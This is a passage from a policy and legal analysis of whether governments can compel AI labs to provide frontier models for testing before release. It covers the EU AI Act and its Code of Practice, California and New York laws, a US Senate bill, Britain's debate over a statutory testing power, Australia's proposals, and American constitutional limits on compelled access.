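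Other provisions, however, suggest that the Commission can act before a model's launch. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must also tell the Commission once they realise that a model still in development will rank among the most advanced. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports that a provider's duties run from the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The power to prevent a model from being made available also supports this reading, though it could refer only to further supply of a model already on sale.

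These provisions have two plausible readings. On the narrower one, a lab has duties during development, but the Commission can enforce them only once the model is on the EU market. If a lab skipped a risk assessment in March and released the model in the EU in June, the Commission could fine it in June but could not have demanded a test in March. On the broader reading, the Commission can evaluate a model before release if the lab intends to sell it in Europe and has told the Commission about it. The definitions favour the narrower reading, but the early notification duty favours the broader one, because early notice would serve little purpose if the Commission could not yet act on it.

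The Commission has done little to settle the matter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had said the AI Office would clarify how the obligations apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. Every example they give of placing a model on the market refers to the European market. The guidelines set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

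A lab can avoid the dispute by launching somewhere else first. Anthropic initially supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Unless Anthropic had also made the model available in Europe or planned to, the Commission would have struggled to claim a right to test it, even on the broader reading. Yet a criminal in another country could use a model to attack a European hospital whether or not European customers could buy it. The Commission's power is firmest when a model goes on sale in the EU, which may be months after people elsewhere have started using it.

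### Models used only inside a lab

Labs often use their models for a long time before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The paper also considers that labs may use their most capable models mainly to develop the next ones, perhaps without ever releasing them.

His argument for coverage starts with the definition of making a model available, which includes supplying it for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity". The definition does not expressly require a customer outside the company, and another EU regulation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

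Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that lab staff seldom use a bare model and instead use it through a system with an interface, tools and permissions. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, and Apollo argues that a model built into such a system should therefore count as placed on the market.

The opposing argument relies on a difference in the Act's wording, which may be deliberate. Article 2 covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also says that a provider's duties should not apply to its own model when used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General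 FAQ* describes much the same exception.

This test would probably cover a model that a lab used privately to screen job applicants in Dublin, because the model affects the applicants' rights. A model that helped engineers design its successor is a harder case. The lab could call this research, and article 2(6) of the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The Commission could reply that the successor is a commercial product and that the lab could not have built it without the earlier model.

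Even if the Commission won that argument, it would still need to show a connection with the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a lab that lets staff in its European offices use an internal system, but says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". A lab might avoid EU law by restricting the model to its staff in California. Pistillo favours including internal use in principle, but treats the question as open.

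| Situation | Can the Commission demand access? |
|---|---|
| The model is on the EU market | Yes, if either ground in Article 92 applies |
| The lab has notified the Commission and plans an EU launch | Disputed; the broader reading allows it |
| The lab has released the model only outside the EU and plans no EU launch | Probably not |
| The lab uses the model internally to provide a service to EU customers | Probably |
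| Staff outside the EU use the model only for research | Probably not |

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that reached the market before 2 August 2025. This exception matters little for pre-deployment access because it does not cover new frontier models.

### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Code of Practice partly makes up for the uncertainty about unreleased models. Its signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to have qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff test it.

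A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call, and found no one qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible, but the signatory makes the initial judgment in each case, and a signatory in a hurry has a reason to decide that an exception applies.

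The Code does not give the AI Office a role in these tests. The signatory chooses the evaluators, who can be private organisations, so it can meet its commitment without any government seeing the model. It must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version, it can send the full report up to 15 working days later. The evidence that might justify an evaluation could therefore reach the AI Office on launch day or later.

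The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and in May 2026 Lawfare still described it as the most prominent major provider outside the Code.

The Commission can test models from providers that signed the Code, such as Anthropic, and from those that did not, such as Meta. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while non-signatories must show this by other adequate means. Lawfare reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

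A lab that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, because the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the underlying duty in the Act. The lab would find it awkward, though, to defend skipping a safeguard that it had accepted as the way to comply. A lab that leaves the Code remains subject to the Act. The Act is therefore a statutory backstop, like the pricing regulations that applied to AbbVie and Eli Lilly when they left Britain's voluntary scheme. The British regulations imposed their levy automatically, whereas the Commission has to decide to demand access.

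### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission said that "technical compliance dialogues" would remain its first choice after 2 August, and that the AI Office might use its formal powers where those talks proved insufficient. When enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had also opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. An engineer could use it to report that a lab had given evaluators a misleading version of a model.

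Starting with talks makes sense because the Commission still depends on labs to explain their systems, and the talks carry more weight now that it can compel an answer. If a lab offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make that promise binding. But the article covers promises to implement mitigation measures, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could use it to bind a lab to early testing of every future model.

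Staffing may also limit formal enforcement. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The AI Office has more than 125 staff for all its work. Experience under the Digital Services Act suggests that the Commission can open cases quickly but takes much longer to finish them. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers, and imposed a €120 million fine two years later, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

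In the best-known European request for a model since the AI Act's powers took effect, the EU obtained access to Claude Mythos 5 by negotiation. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the talks lasted five months, so they began around April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised access to Mythos 5 about three months before granting it.

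The American export-control letter of 12 June then cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The US had lifted the controls by early July, but ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September.

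On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Next Web noted that ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1.

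Neither Regnier's reported statement nor the other accounts of the agreement mentioned a formal demand under Article 92. The Commission may still have made one, to Anthropic or to another lab, because the article does not require it to publish its requests. Anthropic had promised ENISA access before the new powers began, and ENISA got it less than six weeks after they did, so the timing is little help in judging whether the powers had an effect.

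ENISA's access also differs from what the Act provides. The Act gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office and the Commission, and ENISA has no right of its own to demand a model under Article 92. Anthropic's approved partners had already been using Mythos 5 for three months when ENISA began testing.

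## Statutory access in the United States, Britain and Australia

California and New York have passed laws that make labs publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state can require a lab to hand over a model for testing. A bill in the US Senate would give the federal government that power and ban the release of any model whose developer refused to hand it over. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has called the lack of access powers a critical gap. The business secretary opposes a testing law because he fears that Britain would lose the models altogether.

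### Reports under the Defense Production Act

For about a year, the US government compelled labs to report on models they had not released. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

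The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and report the results of their own red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order gave officials no right to repeat a test they doubted, and the American institute still had to obtain models through its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

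A president could bring the reporting duty back without new legislation as long as section 705 of the Act, which lapses unless Congress renews it, is still in force. The section lets the president demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "premises or property" to administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a lab, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously.

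No court has decided whether inspecting "property" could include testing a model. The government could argue that weights on a server are property and that the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it. The lab could reply that a power to inspect does not oblige its engineers to build a version without safeguards.

Section 101 of the Act also lets the government require companies to perform defence contracts ahead of other work, so an agency could place an order for evaluation access. But Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise, and labs do not normally sell helpful-only models.

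### What the states can demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first of the state laws. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in 2025, then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Both states place the heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

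| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published documents | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | Broadly the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| State body that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
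| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Right to test a model | None | None |

Scott Singer and a dozen co-authors studied SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Their report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes the law as trusting labs to design their own safety practices while empowering public bodies to check their claims. Those bodies have to rely on documents, incident reports and employees who come forward, because the state cannot run the model itself. The report accepts that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

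California gets some information about models before their release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but the developer writes the summary and officials cannot test the model to check it.

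SB 53 can also give a voluntary promise some legal force, because it penalises a large developer that does not follow its own published plan. If Anthropic's plan promised CAISI 20 working days with every new model, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. Anthropic earned that much about every 38 minutes at the revenue it reported in February 2026. The company could also drop the promise by changing its plan. The law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might not learn of the change until after the launch.

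California's legislature had earlier passed a bill with stronger checks, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor can discover that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run. But the lab would have chosen and paid the auditor, who would mainly have checked compliance with the law, and the bill would not have given government evaluators access to any model.

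### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. On request, the developer would have to supply whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. This would give the programme white-box access, which the developer could not limit to a connection it controlled.

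A developer that did not comply could not lawfully release the model. As under the FDA's inspection rule, the Energy Department would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The department is also a sensible choice for tests involving weapons, since it runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear warheads and already has secure computers and staff with clearances. It would still need CAISI's experience with frontier models.

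The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, both for refusing to take part and for releasing a model unlawfully. A lab with annual revenue of $14 billion takes in about $38 million a day, so it could pay the minimum and still profit from launching. Enforcing the ban on release would therefore require a court willing to order the lab to stop or to fine it far more than the minimum.

A larger weakness is that the bill has no timetable for testing. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for, and the bill doesn't require the department to finish its tests before the launch. If officials asked for the weights a week before the planned release, the developer could hand them over and launch on schedule. Requiring a minimum number of working days for testing, counted from the day the evaluator confirms that its access works, would fix this. The bill also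 defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model, so the ban on release would not cover internal use.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it has not become law. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

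### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

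The wait and the resident evaluators would address internal use, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves open. If Amodei meant calendar days, the wait would allow roughly 43 to 64 working days for testing, two to three times the time the EU Code treats as appropriate. Evaluators working inside the lab would also be more likely to know that the model existed.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. There is some reason to suspect this. Anthropic already tests its models extensively and works with government evaluators, so new duties would burden it less than a rival without those arrangements. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Companies that agree to slow down together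 may find it easier to keep their lead over other companies.

The wait would also hurt the leading labs, since a lab that had built a much stronger model could not use it for research while its competitors caught up. Anthropic's interest in a rule also does not show that the rule is bad. The strength of Sacks's objection depends largely on who controls the testing. It is strong if the labs write the test standards or choose the evaluators. It is much weaker against a plain duty to give a model to a public evaluator that sets its own tests, because the companies then have little to capture except the threshold that decides which models are covered.

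### Britain's missing testing law

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no testing law followed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would work to make the labs' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator. The group says the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of how Britain could benefit from AI, also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

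Ministers became less definite. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

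His statement to Parliament on 12 October explained how Britain had kept its early access after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described several weeks of work with the labs and the US government, including talks at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. However, AISI's access still depended on those companies and the US government.

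A week later the government added an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy, health and water. The amendment proposed a power that might reach AI developers by another route. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. A consultation would follow, and ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation.

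Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment goes much further, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith objects that the government introduced the amendment at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving Parliament perhaps one day, 26 October, to examine it.

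Smith reads the clause as potentially giving officials a right to test, which California and New York lack. But it would be a poor way to get access before deployment, because a developer becomes a critical supplier when an essential service relies on its model, and by then the model has usually been on sale for some time. Ministers might be able to extend the duty to a supplier's next model through secondary legislation, but they could expect a challenge from the labs if the Act did not clearly allow it.

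### The committee's report of 18 November

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, found that the existing arrangements were not enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but notes that AISI is not a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

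The committee identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. "Lack of statutory powers for model access" is second on the list, after the lack of any definition of acceptable risk. The list has separate entries for the power to stop a deployment, independent verification of labs' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and controls on internal use and training.

The gap on internal use became more pressing within a fortnight. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out part of a letter from AISI while answering Byrne's questions (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI warned that labs were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A British law that applied only to models on sale would let evaluators see such a model only after it had helped to produce its successor.

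Other bodies also want legislation, though not always for the same purpose. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress. It argues that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This supports placing duties on labs, but not specifically a duty to provide models before release.

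The government does not have to accept a committee's recommendations. By convention it replies within two months, in this case by 18 January 2027.

### Would a national law cost Britain access?

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). He warned that a legal step might leave Britain having "lost access to the frontier models". He added that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. The Guardian reported that officials similarly feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models.

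Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is legally right, and the EU has done so for its own market. He and Reynolds disagree about how labs would respond. Reynolds's warning combines two different losses, since labs might stop selling their models in Britain, or they might keep selling them but stop showing them to AISI early.

A lab seems unlikely to give up all its British sales to avoid providing access for testing that it already gives AISI voluntarily. That could change if the law demanded much more, such as the model weights or a delay of several months, or if the White House told labs not to comply.

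Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. If the EU's extra regulation explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected four releases in every hundred. But Britain had no frontier testing law, so other rules or ordinary commercial decisions must explain its 7 per cent. The figures combine delays with refusals to release and count every release equally, so they do not show whether a testing duty would keep the most capable models out of a country.

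The fear that AISI would lose early access is more convincing. Labs now often give AISI a model before it launches anywhere. If the law applied only to sale in Britain, a lab could comply while launching in America first and offering AISI the model only when it was ready to sell to British customers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. AISI could also lose the labs' informal help if it became a regulator.

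Britain has already lost access without passing a law, which weakens Reynolds's position. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 under the voluntary arrangements he wants to preserve. A law tied to British sales would not have secured that model either, but under the voluntary arrangements AISI has no legal power to invoke the next time a developer withholds a model.

Europe's experience also counts somewhat against him. ENISA got Mythos 5 within weeks of the Commission gaining the power to demand models. The law may not have been the reason, but labs kept cooperating with an authority that could compel them. Britain cannot assume the same treatment, because its market is much smaller than the EU's.

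Byrne's argument has its own limits. His committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A condition of sale would do little to constrain a Chinese lab that published its weights for anyone to download, because there might be no British sale to prohibit. The condition also works only if ministers are willing to ban a model whose developer refuses a test. That would be difficult for a government that increasingly uses frontier AI to defend itself. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software across 18 departments, and announced an urgent extension of the work.

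A statutory backstop would reduce the risk that worries Reynolds. Labs that gave AISI an agreed minimum of access could continue under their voluntary agreements, and the compulsory duty would apply only to a lab that refused. Cooperative labs would have no new reason to launch later in Britain, and AISI could leave enforcement to another body. The law would not overcome an objection from Washington, but labs could cite their legal duty in reply.

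### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government consulted on ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models, keep records that outsiders could check, and have their compliance assessed. The consultation paper left open whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator would make those assessments. In December 2025 the government set the guardrails aside in its National AI Plan, choosing to rely on existing laws and promising about A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute.

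A newer proposal would require independent evaluations by law. If the lab hires the evaluator, however, officials may see only a report, as they do under the EU Code, and have no access to the model. The government would have its own access if a regulator could see the full results and either appoint the evaluator or send its own staff. The lab would also need to provide the model before its first release anywhere, not just before its Australian launch.

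Reynolds's worry applies more strongly to Australia, whose market is smaller than Britain's. The Australian government could make compliance cheaper by accepting a test that AISI or the AI Office had already run on the same version of the model. It would then depend on another government's access and willingness to share its findings.

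## Legal limits on compelled access

No American law yet requires a lab to hand over a model for testing, so no court has ruled on such a law. American courts have decided when officials may inspect a business, use its trade secrets or require a license for speech, but lawyers can only predict how those rulings would apply to a frontier model. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the main difficulty in drafting a British law is reaching labs based abroad.

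### Searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Officials usually need a warrant, but the Supreme Court has relaxed that rule for "closely regulated" industries. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, decided in 1987, police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the state already licensed such yards and made them keep records for inspection. It set three conditions:

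- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to the scheme.
- The statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Court has since narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck this down five to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (Sotomayor, 2015), holding that an owner must have a chance to put objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Sotomayor counted only four industries that the Court had recognised as closely regulated in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

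The government could argue that frontier AI should be the fifth closely regulated industry. The Court said in a mining case, quoted in *Burger*, that an industry's newness cannot be decisive, because otherwise inspectors could never enter a nuclear plant without a warrant. Sotomayor also stressed that hotels pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which a judge might not say of a model that can break into computer networks. But federal law has no comprehensive scheme for regulating AI labs. The necessity condition would also be harder to meet, because mine inspectors needed surprise, while tests before release are scheduled. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so the drafter of a New York law could not rely on it.

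Writing the review into the law is safer and adds little burden. The evaluator would issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that an agency can make without showing that a violation is likely. A lab that objected could go to an administrative law judge, and fines would start only after the judge had ruled. Justice Sotomayor expected such objections to be rare and cited a count of about 335 federal subpoena powers of this kind.

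A lab might still argue that barring release while the judge considers its objection is itself a penalty. The government's best answer would be that the ban applies to every covered model until its test is complete, whether or not the lab objects. *Patel* gives this some support, because it lets police guard a register they think the owner may alter, provided the hearing comes soon. A statute could require a ruling within five working days. For the few inspections that must be unannounced, such as one to check whether a lab is secretly using a model internally, a judge can issue a warrant without hearing from the lab first.

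### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this requirement covers trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Monsanto had given safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides, and objected to the agency publishing the data or using them to assess rivals' products. The outcome depended on the legal rules for disclosure and use that were in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

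| Date of submission | What the statute then provided | Would disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect designated trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Detailed rules on when the agency could use or disclose data | No, if it followed those rules |

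Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data, arguing that publishing them would also be a taking.

A testing law should therefore state, before labs submit anything, who may see their information and what the evaluator may publish. A broad promise of secrecy would reassure labs but could make later disclosure expensive. If CAISI received models under written promises of confidentiality, and Congress later let officials share what they had learned, the labs would have claims similar to Monsanto's over the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978.

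Even a lab with a good takings claim probably could not stop the test. The Court held that a company cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. But a leading lab's secrets might be worth billions of dollars, so officials would have reason to avoid the risk of having to pay for them.

*Monsanto* also has limits. The company had accepted disclosure in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, which the government had long regulated. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, noting that raisins are not dangerous. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists, even though tobacco is dangerous. A lab would cite both cases,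 but they are stronger arguments against publishing its secrets than against a confidential test.

### Entry and the demand for weights

Requiring a lab to admit evaluators to its premises also raises the question of whether that access is a taking. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a right to enter private property is a taking however briefly anyone uses it.

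The majority made exceptions that probably cover AI testing. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, because the owner never had a right to refuse it. The government may also make access a condition of a permit if the condition is closely connected to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. The Court's examples were inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear material. Justice Breyer, dissenting, worried that the ruling would threaten inspections ranging from food products to preschools, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. The majority replied that health and safety inspections "will generally not constitute takings".

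A lab could cite *Cedar Point*, where the Court repeated that "basic and familiar uses of property" are not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the owner gives up a constitutional right. The lab would argue that selling software is such a use. The government would reply that selling a model able to help with a biological weapon is closer to selling a pesticide than to selling raisins.

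How a demand for model weights would fare depends on how much the evaluator takes. No court has decided any of the cases below.

| Demand | Search | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model on the lab's servers | Probably lawful if the lab can object first | Little risk, since no secret leaves the lab |
| Inspect the weights on the lab's servers for 20 working days | The same, if the order explains why the test needs the weights | Probably a valid condition of release, if the findings stay confidential |
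| Deliver a copy of the weights | Harder to justify if inspection at the lab would be enough | A serious claim, especially if officials can keep or share the copy |
| Let officials arrive unannounced and copy the weights | Probably needs a warrant | Likely to depend on whether the search was lawful and what happens to the copy |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow the third kind of demand. Its sponsors could lower the risk by requiring the Energy Department to test models on the lab's servers unless it gave written reasons for needing a copy, and to delete any copy afterward.

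### Speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a law that delays the release until a test is finished could be a prior restraint.

Several writers think the First Amendment applies. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech rather than conduct, and that letting the government decide what a model may output would be worse than protecting that output. An essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of expression with a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Rules on them would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A lab might also use Mark and Scher's argument that training a model to drop one behaviour can change others unpredictably, so a safety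 requirement may alter the model's output on unrelated subjects.

Others focus on what weights do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which are mainly instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on source code because of what the code does, even though source code is far more expressive than weights. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs lack a protected speaker, but that rules on tools for speaking still face a less demanding review.

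The second group has the better argument about weights, since people don't read them to learn what a lab thinks. But that argument doesn't settle the claims of users, who write and read with the model and are also affected by a delay. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect the text people produce with a model, and probably its training algorithms, but not its weights.

A licence that requires only that the lab give the government access would also avoid much of this dispute. If the lab can release the model after 20 working days of testing whatever the results, the delay does not depend on the content of the model's output. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important government interest and a rule substantially related to it. A power to block a model because it explains how to make a pathogen is more vulnerable to challenge, since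 it depends on the content of the answers. The government could still cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required of licensing schemes for speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. For AI, this would mean publishing the threshold for covered models, fixing the length of the test, providing a fast appeal, and requiring the government to justify holding a model back after the test. Courts have tolerated delays of several weeks. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start proceedings over obscene photographs they had seized, and courts 60 more to finish them. Twenty working days is within that range,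 though seized photographs are only loosely comparable to software.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime even so. That is sensible, because most of these protections are also good administrative practice. The unpublished White House framework would fail the requirement of clear standards if Congress made it compulsory. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that an unclear power to sanction labs endangers protected expression. A San Francisco court has already found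 that the Department of War punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the concern is more than theoretical.

Open weights carry the highest risk of litigation because releasing them most resembles publication. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

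A lab might also object that making it build a helpful-only version for evaluators is compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016 against an order to write software for unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court settled the question. A drafter can largely avoid the objection by requiring only the versions that the lab's own staff already use, as the EU's implementing regulation does.

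Predictions about speech deserve particular caution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the work by Mark and Scher but describes it, in a note accompanying Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point on a subject outside the institute's expertise.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict governments from demanding source code. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement bars such demands even when they are not a condition of sale.

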